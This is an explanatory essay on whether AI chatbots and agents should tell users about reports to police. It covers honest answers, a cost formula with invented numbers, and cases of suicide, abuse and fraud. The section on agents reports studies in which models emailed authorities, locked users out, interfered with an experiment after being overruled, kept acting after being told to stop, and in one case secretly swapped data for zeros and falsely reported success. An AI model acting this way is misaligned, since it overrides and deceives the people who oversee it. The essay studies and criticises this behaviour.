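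Telling an arsonist to stop is different, because the demand protects the landlord and gains the AI nothing. But a company that trained a model to make such threats would need to be confident that the model would never make threats for its own gain. The company could avoid this problem by having the chatbot say, "I won't help with this, and people at the company may read what you've written." This warning gives the man a reason to stop without offering him a deal.

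A chatbot without access to email can truthfully say "I will not report you", but an employee of the company that runs it can still call the police an hour later. The title of *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* makes the same point. A user is unlikely to notice that the promise covers only the chatbot, especially if he has come to trust it. According to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), there is already broad evidence that long, flattering conversations with chatbots can create strong feelings of intimacy and trust, including among troubled people. Users with such feelings are the most likely to rely on a promise of secrecy, and some of them are also the most likely to be reported.

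### Why a chatbot usually cannot know

In the Florida case, a human reviewer judged the woman's threat credible, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. Nobody had yet made that decision when Claude replied to her first message. Claude could have learned of it later only if somebody had added it to the conversation or given Claude a way to look it up.

A chatbot bases its replies on its training, the conversation so far, and any instructions or tools the company supplies. It may therefore know the company's published policy, though perhaps an old version. For example, one xAI privacy policy that Cheon and colleagues list took effect on 24 August 2026. A model trained that spring could describe only an earlier policy unless it looked up the new one. A chatbot cannot tell from any of this information whether a particular conversation has reached a reviewer.

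In June 2025, OpenAI's staff debated whether to report the future Tumbler Ridge attacker. Some employees urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders overrode them. Even with perfect knowledge of the policy, ChatGPT could not have predicted that decision, so it had no way to know that telling the user "You are being reported" would have been wrong and "Nobody is going to report you" would have turned out to be right.

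*Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025), by Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University and Michael Moreno, a former researcher there, compares AI companies' websites and technical documents with their chatbots' replies to questions about responsible AI. Their later paper, *AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content*, covers Anthropic, Baidu (the Chinese company behind the chatbot ERNIE) and Meta. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November 2026.

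*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* sets out, under the heading "Claude doesn't know either", to trace the chain of decisions that leads from a flagged message to a call to the police. Another heading reads "The bot promised, the contract didn't". Anthropic's terms leave reports to the company's sole discretion, so nothing in them would support a user who relied on a reassuring answer from Claude.

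If a chatbot's answer matches its maker's website, the model may have learned the website's wording in training, so the match is weak evidence about what the staff do. A mismatch is more informative, because at least one of the two must be wrong or out of date. Company statements can also be a poor guide to the chatbot's behaviour. The 2025 paper notes that OpenAI claims not to permit violent content from ChatGPT, but that a reporter got detailed instructions for murder from it that July.

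The simplest way for a company to give its chatbot better information is to supply an approved, up-to-date description of the reporting process for it to use whenever the subject comes up. The company could also tell the chatbot when a reviewer opens a conversation or decides to report it. The chatbot could then answer truthfully about that case, but a persistent user might get it to reveal the review or report. A company that worries about tipping off dangerous users has a good reason not to tell the chatbot about the reviewer's decision.

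### What agents do when they can act for themselves

An agent that can send email is in a different position, because it has information about what it has tried to do. Its maker may also have published rules on how it should treat the people it works for. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has published such rules in Claude's Constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec, but Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. They quote three relevant aims from the Constitution. Claude should not deceive or manipulate its "principal hierarchy", meaning the company and the people it acts for. It should not secretly sabotage or hold back on work they have given it. It should also behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

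These aims count against lying to a user about a report, and against pretending to help a dangerous user while deliberately working badly to slow him down. Openly refusing to help would not conflict with these aims.

AI agents that contact the authorities drew wide attention for the first time in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In the system card, the document that describes its tests of a new model, Anthropic reported that Claude frequently took drastic action when users were engaged in egregious wrongdoing, the model had access to a command line, and its instructions included something like "take initiative". This included locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

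Many developers were angry. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* at first called the behaviour a "feature", then corrected this because Anthropic had not designed it intentionally. *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* says most of the outrage came from people who misunderstood the conditions under which it happened. It also reports that the programmer Simon Willison used a benchmark called SnitchBench to test what models do when given evidence of fraud and an email tool. He concluded that "they pretty much all will" report the user to the authorities.

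So models other than Claude also behaved this way. O'Reilly describes a common explanation, that models receive conflicting instructions. A model told not to assist illegal activity and also to respect the user's privacy has to resolve the conflict somehow when it finds evidence of a crime.

Neither Anthropic's summary nor Willison's conclusion settles whether the models told the user. A user who is locked out of his computer will know that something has happened, but may not know about an email to the police. A benchmark that counts only the emails would give the same score to an agent that warned the user and one that didn't.

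Lynch and colleagues did count this in a related study of newer models in the summer of 2026, in which nobody calls the police. The agent works for a fictional team at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on a model out of concern for the model's welfare. The project leader has overruled the agent, and the experiment is scheduled for that night. In each run of the study, the agent could comply, refuse, or interfere without permission, either openly or in secret.

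| Model, 20 runs each | Interfered and told the team | Interfered in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 |
| Seven other models together (140 runs) | 45 | 0 |

The agents interfered in 100 of the 240 runs and told the team in 88 of those 100. Excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, they told the team in 80 of 81 cases. The agents were therefore mostly open about interfering, but they often told the team only after acting. If an agent reported a user to the police in the same way, the user would find out only afterwards and have no chance to correct a mistake first.

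These counts have several limitations. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario until some models produced them, so they warn against ranking models by these rates. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, classified the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, and it could behave differently elsewhere. The most important limitation is that the agents were dealing with colleagues who could overrule them, not a user who might be dangerous.

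In one transcript, Gemini justified acting secretly with the same argument police have against tipping off suspects. It wrote that cancelling the job openly would alert the project leader and her colleagues, who would probably just restart it, so "the key, then, is to intervene subtly". It then replaced the data the experiment needed with a file of zeros and reported that everything had gone well. The people it deceived had done nothing illegal. A general rule that an agent may hide its actions from anyone who would obstruct them would therefore be dangerous, because an agent that is wrong about the facts or the ethics can apply it just as easily as one that is right.

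A second scenario from the same study comes closer to a report. Marcus, a founder who is closing his company, has paid himself $35,000 without his investors' knowledge. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the investors a notice containing his misleading figures, then found evidence of what he had done and passed it to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop taking actions. While he was away, it wrote to investors anyway and told them not to rely on the notice. His order suggests that he knew something of what the agent was doing, but he had no chance to answer this second accusation before it went out. In another run, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice and explained that the figures were wrong. Marcus could still look for another way to mislead his investors, but he knew what the agent had refused to do and why.

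The study also includes agents that coach people to disclose confidential information themselves. Such an agent could cause a report without contacting the authorities itself, and could then truthfully tell the user that it had not reported anyone.

O'Reilly expected in 2025 that once legislators knew an AI could inform the police, they would insist that it do so to protect people from crime. If legislators insist on this, they will also have to decide what the agent tells its user. The tests suggest that this should not depend on which model the person uses.

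### When the AI keeps asking after someone has decided to report

In the earlier example of the man who threatened to burn down his landlord's house, a reviewer decides at nine in the evening to report him, and the police expect to reach him at ten. He is still talking to the chatbot, which is asking him questions.

Chatbots often ask questions, usually to be more useful. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes how the future Tumbler Ridge attacker told ChatGPT about a fault in a home-made gun magazine. ChatGPT asked what kind of magazine it was and how many rounds it should hold, and offered to work out a solution. Nobody had decided to report that user, but the exchange shows how readily a chatbot can ask for more detail about something dangerous when it treats the conversation as a technical problem.

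After nine o'clock, the same habit can produce evidence, because each new answer the user gives may end up in a police file. If the chatbot doesn't know about the report, it isn't deceiving anyone, but the company knows how the answers may be used. The company could end the chat, which might alert the user, let the chatbot carry on as before, or give it new instructions.

Continuing the conversation might save someone, because police could learn from the man's answers whether the landlord is at home and whether the man has already set out. His answers could also help him if they showed that he was a hundred miles away and only angry about his deposit. But he believes he is talking to a machine that is there to help him, and what he adds could increase his sentence. A social worker who had decided to report a client would not normally let him keep confiding in her for another hour without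 a reminder. Here, the same reminder could be unsafe if it prompted the man to set out with a can of petrol.

A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to ask only questions whose answers would matter even if no court ever saw them. "Is anyone in the house tonight?" and "Is there somebody who could come and sit with you?" both pass this test. "How long have you been planning this?" mostly fails, although a counsellor might have a good reason to ask it. The chatbot should refuse to help with the fire and should never encourage him to talk by suggesting that the conversation is private. If the police ask the company to keep him talking, the company moves closer to acting as a government agent. Yahoo's Sean Zadig feared that acting as one would make such investigations unconstitutional.

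In their letters, the prosecutors call for chatbots to enter a "crisis protocol" when someone interested in firearms shows violent or suicidal intent, according to WSOC-TV. If the protocol replaced ordinary follow-up questions with questions about safety, it would help with the timing, because the chatbot would stop drawing out details before any reviewer had read the chat. And the user would learn only that software had reacted to his words.

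But the prosecutors also want a protocol that users can't undo by calling the conversation role play. That would close an obvious loophole, but it would also mean that a novelist couldn't stop the protocol by explaining to the chatbot that she is writing fiction. She would need a way to reach a person who could read her draft.

### "Are you reporting me?"

At half past nine, the man asks the chatbot directly. It can answer him, decline to answer, or deny that anyone is reporting him.

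If the chatbot hasn't been told about the reviewer's decision, it can answer honestly and reveal almost nothing by saying, "I can't contact the police from this chat. People at the company can read conversations and may report serious threats. I don't know whether anyone has read this one, and I might not be told if they had." A chatbot with no access to reviewers' decisions can give the same answer to the novelist or anyone else who asks, so the answer doesn't show whether the person asking has been reported.

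One could object, with some justification, that this is a trick, because the company knows the answer and has kept it from the chatbot. If the chatbot said only "I don't know", the man might take that as a good sign. Adding "I might not be told" is meant to prevent this, and it makes the answer fair enough, even though it won't satisfy him.

The chatbot faces a harder choice if it does know about the report. A truthful "yes" gives the user prior notice, and he may then flee, destroy evidence or attack early. Declining to answer conceals the report only if the chatbot also declines when there is no report. Suppose 10,000 users ask the question and the company has decided to report ten of them. If the chatbot declines to answer those ten and ten others, anyone who gets a refusal has a one in two chance of being reported. If it declines to answer all 10,000, a user who gets a refusal still has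 a one in 1,000 chance, the same as before he asked.

Refusing to answer anyone also has a drawback, since 9,990 people with nothing to fear get an ominous reply. Many of them would find "I don't know, and this is how it works" less alarming. That is another reason to keep the reviewer's decision out of the chat, because this answer is honest only if the chatbot has no access to the decision.

If the chatbot falsely tells the man that nobody is reporting him, he may stay at his keyboard until the police arrive, and the landlord's family will be safe. Many people would forgive a police negotiator who told the same lie to one man. But a company that lets its chatbot lie here has adopted a policy for every user in his position. The policy works only while users believe the denials, and they would have less reason to believe them once a prosecutor had read one out in court. The chatbot could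 then no longer reassure people who really had nothing to fear. A false denial is also hard to reconcile with the Constitution's aim of not deceiving the people Claude acts for, at least as Lynch and colleagues quote it, without an exception for dangerous users.

An agent that has itself emailed the police can't truthfully say it doesn't know of a report. If asked, it has to admit the email, refuse to discuss it or lie, and a refusal protects the secret only if the agent always refuses such questions. In the experiment with the file of zeros, the project leader eventually asked Gemini whether the run had used the approved data and whether it had left any changes out of its summary. Gemini then admitted what it had done, and explained that her questions had "left me no room to lie by omission". One transcript doesn't show that models generally confess when asked directly, but it does show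 how a direct question can prevent an agent from simply keeping quiet. Whoever gives an agent the power to contact the police should decide in advance how it will respond to such questions.

A suicidal user may ask the same question because she is afraid that officers will come to her door. The chatbot couldn't guarantee that it would not report her, though saying so would be kind. ChatGPT could instead tell her that OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time. If she had named a trusted contact, it should add that OpenAI might alert that person.

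## Choosing when to tell the user, case by case

When a company's reviewer has just decided to report a user, the company can still choose whether to tell the user first. That is no longer possible once an AI agent has emailed the police. Telling users first may prevent mistaken reports, but it may also change what dangerous people do, for better or worse. A short formula combines these effects.

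### A rule for comparing prior notice with an unannounced report

Telling the user first, and listening to the reply, is better than reporting without notice when

(1 − p)cF + pdH > ptH

The symbols mean:

- p: the chance that the user is dangerous, so 1 − p is the chance that he is not
- c: the chance that notice clears an innocent user, for example because he sends the reviewer the novel that the "threat" came from
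- F: the harm done by a mistaken report
- H: the harm that the user has threatened
- d: the chance that notice makes a dangerous user stop when an unannounced report would not have stopped him
- t: the chance that notice makes a dangerous user do worse than he would have done after an unannounced report

On average, notice spares innocent users harm of (1 − p)cF and prevents harm of pdH by persuading dangerous users to stop. It also causes an average harm of ptH, because some dangerous users respond by attacking early, hiding a weapon or talking the reviewer out of a report that would have stopped them. F and H need the same unit, so the examples below set F at 1, and an H of 10 means the threatened harm is ten times as bad as a mistaken report. All the numbers are invented.

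Suppose a user has an argument at work and then writes that his manager "deserves whatever's coming to him". The threat is vague, so p is 0.05, c is 0.6, H is 10, d is 0.2 and t is 0.1.

- For notice: 0.95 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.57 + 0.10 = 0.67
- Against notice: 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.05

Notice is clearly better. Suppose another user writes that he has bought a gun and will be outside his ex-wife's office on Friday. This is a concrete plan, so p is 0.6, c is 0.3, H is 100, d is 0.1 and t is 0.15.

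- For notice: 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.12 + 6 = 6.12
- Against notice: 0.6 × 0.15 × 100 = 9

Here the company should report him without telling him first.

### How far the answer depends on d and t

Subtracting pdH from both sides gives (1 − p)cF > p(t − d)H. If notice stops at least as many dangerous users as it provokes, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and notice is better as long as it clears some innocent users. If it provokes more than it stops, notice is better only if t − d is less than (1 − p)cF ÷ (pH).

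For the concrete plan, that limit is 0.12 ÷ 60, or 0.002. If notice provokes at least three more users than it stops out of every thousand dangerous users, the company should not give notice. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether d or t is larger, and swapping their values reverses it.

| Case | d | t | For notice | Against notice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague threat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.05 | Tell first |
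| Vague threat, worst possible reaction | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | Tell first |
| Concrete plan | 0.1 | 0.15 | 6.12 | 9 | Report first |
| Concrete plan, values swapped | 0.15 | 0.1 | 9.12 | 6 | Tell first |

Notice looks much safer in the case of the vague threat, since it is the better choice even if it provokes every dangerous user. But that result depends on a fairly low H. If the man's remark might have meant a mass shooting, and H were 100 instead of 10, notice would be the worse choice once t rose above about 0.31.

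Nobody has measured d or t for users of AI systems, but the way the police respond puts some limits on them. A warning can't prevent an attack that an unannounced report would have prevented. If the police would stop 95% of dangerous users, d can be at most 0.05, while t could be much higher. A warning could help more where the police are slow or have little information. Companies could also get rough evidence from cases in which they already ban users, by comparing those banned before the call to the police with those banned after it. The comparison would be imperfect because reviewers probably call sooner about the people who worry them most.

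The value of c depends on how the company behaves. A company that tells users it will report them but doesn't read their replies will clear almost nobody, so c falls to about zero and the rule reduces to whether d exceeds t.

The rule leaves out several things that matter:

- It gives no weight to a right to be heard, or to honesty for its own sake.
- It adds up harms to different people as if they were interchangeable. The ex-wife in the example never agreed to run a greater risk so that other men could avoid a mistaken visit from the police.
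- It ignores everyone else who uses the service. Some will confide less if they see such notices online, and a few will learn how to avoid detection.
- It treats notice as harmless to innocent users who get one, though a message about the police at two in the morning could badly frighten somebody who was joking.

It also compares only two options. The company can still tell the user later if prior notice is the worse option, and making no report may be best even if prior notice is the better one. Cheon and colleagues would, as a rule, reserve reports for grave and imminent physical danger to an identifiable target, with a narrow exception for concrete preparations. The man angry with his manager would fall well short of that, so he should get an honest question in the chat and perhaps a warning. The man with the gun should be reported.

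A strict threshold for reports therefore leaves fewer cases in which it makes sense to tell the user first. With the other numbers for the concrete plan unchanged, prior notice would be the better choice only if p were below about 6%, and a company that reports people who are that unlikely to be dangerous is probably reporting too many.

### A suicidal user

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, spent months telling a ChatGPT therapist persona named Harry about her suffering. WXXI News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how bad it was. She died by suicide in February 2025, and her family learned of the conversation, nearly 1,800 pages long, only months later. Her case strongly supports involving another person, though not necessarily the police.

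OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT has 900 million users, as WXXI News notes, that is 1.35 million people. Reporting one in a hundred of them would send the authorities 13,500 reports a week, compared with the roughly 200 referrals OpenAI made to law enforcement in one quarter.

Cheon and colleagues recommend sending cases of self-harm risk to crisis support or to emergency services that can reduce the danger. They note that suicide is not a crime in most countries, and cite a warning that automated detection can lead to confrontations with police or needless hospitalisation.

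The chatbot should therefore warn most suicidal users during the conversation. If the user has named a trusted contact, it might say, "I'm worried about you. I can't call anyone from here. The company may tell your trusted contact that you could be in danger, but it won't send them this chat. Shall I give you the number of a crisis line, or help you work out what to say to someone you know?" Companies would have to test whether their chatbots say something like this. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources.

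If a user writes that she has just taken an overdose, staff should call an ambulance without waiting for her agreement and tell her at once that they have done so. They should not promise that police will stay away, because the company can't control whom the emergency service sends.

The user should be able to reply to a human reviewer immediately. If she explains that she was quoting song lyrics, the reviewer might not need to call emergency services. But if she has mentioned pills, the reviewer should be slow to cancel the ambulance. If the alert was a mistake, she should be able to have the company's record corrected so that the next reviewer doesn't treat her as someone who has already attempted suicide.

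California now requires operators of companion chatbots to notify parents in certain cases if their child has threatened self-harm. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) describes the law, Senate Bill 1119, which is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. A 14-year-old may dread a message to a parent more than a report to the authorities. Operators should explain the rule at sign-up in words a child can follow, and the chatbot should repeat it when self-harm comes up.

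The same law lets a harmed child, or a parent acting for the child, sue over violations, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Operators may therefore prefer to alert parents in doubtful cases, which makes it more important to have a way to correct mistakes.

### A victim describing abuse

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband has broken her wrist and asks how to explain it at work. The formula doesn't fit her case, because p, d and t describe a dangerous user, and here the danger comes from her husband. The decision depends on what he will do if he finds out, which she can probably judge better than any reviewer.

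The company should tell her before it reports anything and give her a real say in the decision. It should do this in the chat while she is evidently there, because her husband might see a notification. It could say, "Someone on our staff has read this because you may be in danger. We haven't contacted anyone. Is it safe to talk here? Would you like us to ask the police to check on you, or would that make things worse?"

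The weakness is that her husband might be the one who answers. A reviewer could compare the reply with her earlier messages but could never be certain who wrote it. So if she has written that he is breaking down the bathroom door, the company should call the police regardless of the next message. It should not mention the call on her screen, because he may be about to seize the device. It can tell her once officers have reached her.

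If the company does make a report, she should be able to see exactly what it sent. A reviewer might write that her children watched the assault when she had said they were at school, and the error could affect a custody dispute. She should be able to have the company send the police a correction and give her a copy. Cheon and colleagues note that the people a user writes about also become subjects of the information, so the company should leave out anything about her husband, sister or children that the police don't need.

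### A suspected abuser

A man writes that he shook his girlfriend's two-year-old last night and that the boy "seems fine". The man may be asking for help, and the boy may be badly hurt. The man should already have seen a standing notice that the company may report violence, but once a reviewer decides to report him, telling him first would be a mistake, because he lives with the child, who is too young to explain what happened, and he could pressure the girlfriend before anyone else talks to her.

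With invented values of 0.5 for p, 0.3 for c, 1 for F and 30 for H, telling the user is worse than staying silent once t exceeds d by more than 0.01. But an F of 1 may be far too low, because a mistaken report of child abuse can lead to a man losing his job or a child being separated from a parent. If F were 10, the limit would rise to 0.1, and silence would be better only if telling the user made things worse fairly often. That seems likely when the suspect and the child share a home, but less likely when the child is safely in hospital.

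In the meantime, the chatbot should tell him that a child who has been shaken needs to see a doctor immediately, even if the child looks well. This advice holds whether or not anyone has made a report, and it could save the boy's life.

In this case, the company should notify the man after the police or children's services have confirmed that the boy and his mother are safe. It should write to him alone and tell him what it sent and to whom. If the company's own software flagged the messages and nobody in his household complained, it should tell him that too, so that he does not blame his girlfriend.

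The user can contest the company's report by showing, for example, that the reviewer misread a message about something his own father did to him. The company should send that explanation to the agency. The agency and the courts should decide whether he hurt the boy, and their procedures give him a better chance to answer the accusation than a chatbot company could.

Someone who writes that he is afraid he might hurt a child, but has done nothing and has no plan to, needs to be told early what could lead to a report and which service can help him. Reporting him immediately would punish him for asking for help.

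### An employee whose AI agent finds apparent fraud

An accounts clerk asks an AI agent to check a year of supplier invoices. The agent finds three payments, totalling £42,000, to a firm registered at the finance director's home address. The payments may be theft, or the board may have approved them in a meeting whose minutes the agent hasn't seen.

Cheon and colleagues argue that a risk to property or rights alone doesn't justify a report. The companies' documents allow reporting more broadly. Meta lists fraud prevention among its reasons for sharing information, and Microsoft's privacy statement mentions referring trafficking in stolen property to law enforcement. Even so, neither the agent nor its provider has much reason to contact the police before telling the clerk, because losing the money will rarely put a life at risk and a single document may clear everything up. If p is 0.2, c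 is 0.7, F is 1 and H is 3, telling the clerk first is better unless t exceeds d by more than 0.93.

The agent should tell the clerk in its next message: "Three payments went to a firm registered at the finance director's home address. I don't know whether the board approved them. I haven't contacted anyone else or changed any records. I won't prepare the fourth payment until someone authorised has looked at this."

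The clerk may know the explanation, or may want to take the matter to a compliance officer, a lawyer or a regulator. The clerk should make that choice. If the agent emailed the police by itself, the finance director would probably assume the clerk had done it, and the clerk might face retaliation for a decision no person had made.

This advice would fail if the clerk had set up the payments, because the notice would give the clerk time to alter the books. The employer can prepare for this by naming someone else to receive the agent's concerns at the same time, and by telling staff about the arrangement before they use the agent. Under the same arrangement, the agent can also openly keep a copy of the invoices. At a bank, tipping-off law may forbid telling the customer involved, so the matter should stay with the clerk and the compliance officer.

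The clerk or the finance director should be able to contest the finding by adding the missing minutes to the agent's record, and a person should then decide whether any suspicion remains. An instruction to drop the subject should not count as an answer, but it also should not permit the agent to write to outsiders, as GPT-5.5 did in the experiment with the founder Marcus.

### What a later notice should contain

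The notice to the suspected abuser, or to anyone else who hears after a report, should contain:

- the date of the report and the authority that received it
- the exact passages and account details that the company sent
- the published criterion that the reviewer applied
- the reason for any delay in telling the user
- an address for a reply, and a date by which someone will answer it
- a warning that the police may see the reply, so the user may want to speak to a lawyer first

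The company could easily copy out the passages if it had followed Cheon and colleagues and sent the police only relevant excerpts and necessary identifying information, leaving them to seek anything more through legal process.

A notice sent before a decision can be much shorter: "A staff member is deciding whether to tell the police about your messages from this afternoon. If we have misunderstood them, you can reply here by 6 p.m. The police may see your reply."

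Someone other than the original reviewer should read the user's objections. The user might argue that another person wrote the messages, that the reviewer missed the context, or that the messages did not meet the published criterion. If the objection succeeds, the company can send the police a correction, give the user a copy, restore the account and remove the warning flag from its records. It should also count the case as an error in its public statistics.

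Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends response deadlines and human review of high-risk complaints about harmful chatbot answers. A complaint about a mistaken police report deserves at least the same treatment, and the deadline matters more because an investigation may be going on while the user waits.

### Three proposals and their current status

Three recent proposals would each give users part of this. The framework in the middle column comes from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, and the California bill is Assembly Bill 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act.

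| | Cheon and colleagues | New York University framework | California's AB 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | Published criteria and procedure | Published policy on escalating violent cases | Published protocol for crises |
| In-conversation warning | For concerns that fall short of a report | Not in the published summary | After a first statement of intent to harm oneself or others |
| Prior notice of a report | No | Not in the published summary | No, but the user learns that a person will review the chat |
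| Later notice | Yes, once the risk has ended | Not in the published summary | No |
| Written reasons | For delaying or omitting notice | Not in the published summary | For whatever the reviewer decides |
| Status in early December 2026 | Academic recommendation | Policy proposal | Stalled in the state Senate, almost certainly lapsed |

Of the three proposals, only Cheon and colleagues' clearly includes telling people about a report. They call later notice "recommended" rather than "required", partly because none of the norms they examined obliges anyone to give notice unprompted. They did not examine HIPAA's rule on adult victims of abuse, which obliges professionals to tell the patient promptly about a report, so there is more precedent for a firm duty than they recognize.

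Their exceptions are also loose. A company could withhold notice because telling the user "would obstruct an investigation", without setting a date to reconsider. American agencies that delay notice of a data demand must justify the delay again after 90 days, and companies could adopt the same interval. The paper dates from October 2026, and press coverage of OpenAI's announcements later that autumn mentions no such promise.

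The New York University framework deals mainly with when to report. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911*, it separates what a provider does itself from what it tells the government. People would review each case, and providers would report only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities. Providers would have discretion over worrying content that is not clearly illegal, and 988, the American suicide and crisis line, could help in some cases.

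Under a university centre's framework, providers would have to publish their escalation policy and follow it, but would have no general duty to monitor users. This would give users better standing notice than most have today. The framework has no legal force, but any company could add a paragraph about notifying users later to the recommended policy.

AB 1988 gives the most detail about what the user sees on screen. Its original version, introduced in February, provided for a 20-minute pause when a user repeated a threat of suicide or violence. The 14 April version replaced this with a pause that lasts until a person has read the messages. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), the chatbot would respond to a first "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates intent or desire to harm oneself or others, by warning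 the user that a second within 72 hours will stop the conversation until a human moderator has reviewed it. It would also encourage the user to contact 988.

If the second came, the chatbot would stop replying and explain that it was waiting for the moderator. The moderator could end the pause, close the account or notify "any appropriate contacts or authorities", and would have to record the reasons. The committee considers that general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, so the bill could have applied to far more than apps sold as friends or partners. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed the bill, arguing that its definition was too broad.

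This is close to what the rule above supports for someone who has made a vague threat. He gets a warning, time to calm down and a person's attention before anyone calls the police. The bill gives him no right to explain himself during the pause, but it allows the operator to communicate with him, so a moderator could ask what he meant.

If the user has a gun and has chosen a date, the pause would have the same drawback as a ban, because it would alert him before the police had reached anyone.

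The wording of the pause message could also mislead users. According to the text of *AB 1988* (2026) on GovBuddy, the chatbot would have to explain that the pause is meant to "interrupt rumination and reduce emotional intensity", and the operator could not describe it as a punishment or an enforcement action. That is sensible for a suicidal user, but a user who had threatened his neighbour could read the same message while a moderator was calling the police. The operator's published protocol would have to cover contacting the authorities, but the bill would not require the chatbot to mention this during the pause. The chatbot could fix this by adding, "The person reviewing this chat may contact the police if someone else is in danger."

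Suicidal users would face a different risk, because the bill sets no deadline for the moderator and they could wait for hours with only a telephone number on the screen. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* similarly predicts that an earlier California law will lead chatbots to repeat the 988 number at any hint of distress or end the conversation. For someone like Rottenberg, who had told nobody else, an unexplained silence from the chatbot could be dangerous. Limiting the pause to threats against others, or having a trained person take over the chat within minutes, would reduce that risk.

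CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) records that the bill passed the Assembly and reached the Senate on 21 May. GovBuddy lists three Senate committee hearings in June, all cancelled at the request of the bill's author, Gail Pellerin. The last, on 26 June, was marked as final. California's two-year session ended on 31 August, and unfinished bills do not carry over, so a legislator would almost certainly have to reintroduce the proposal.
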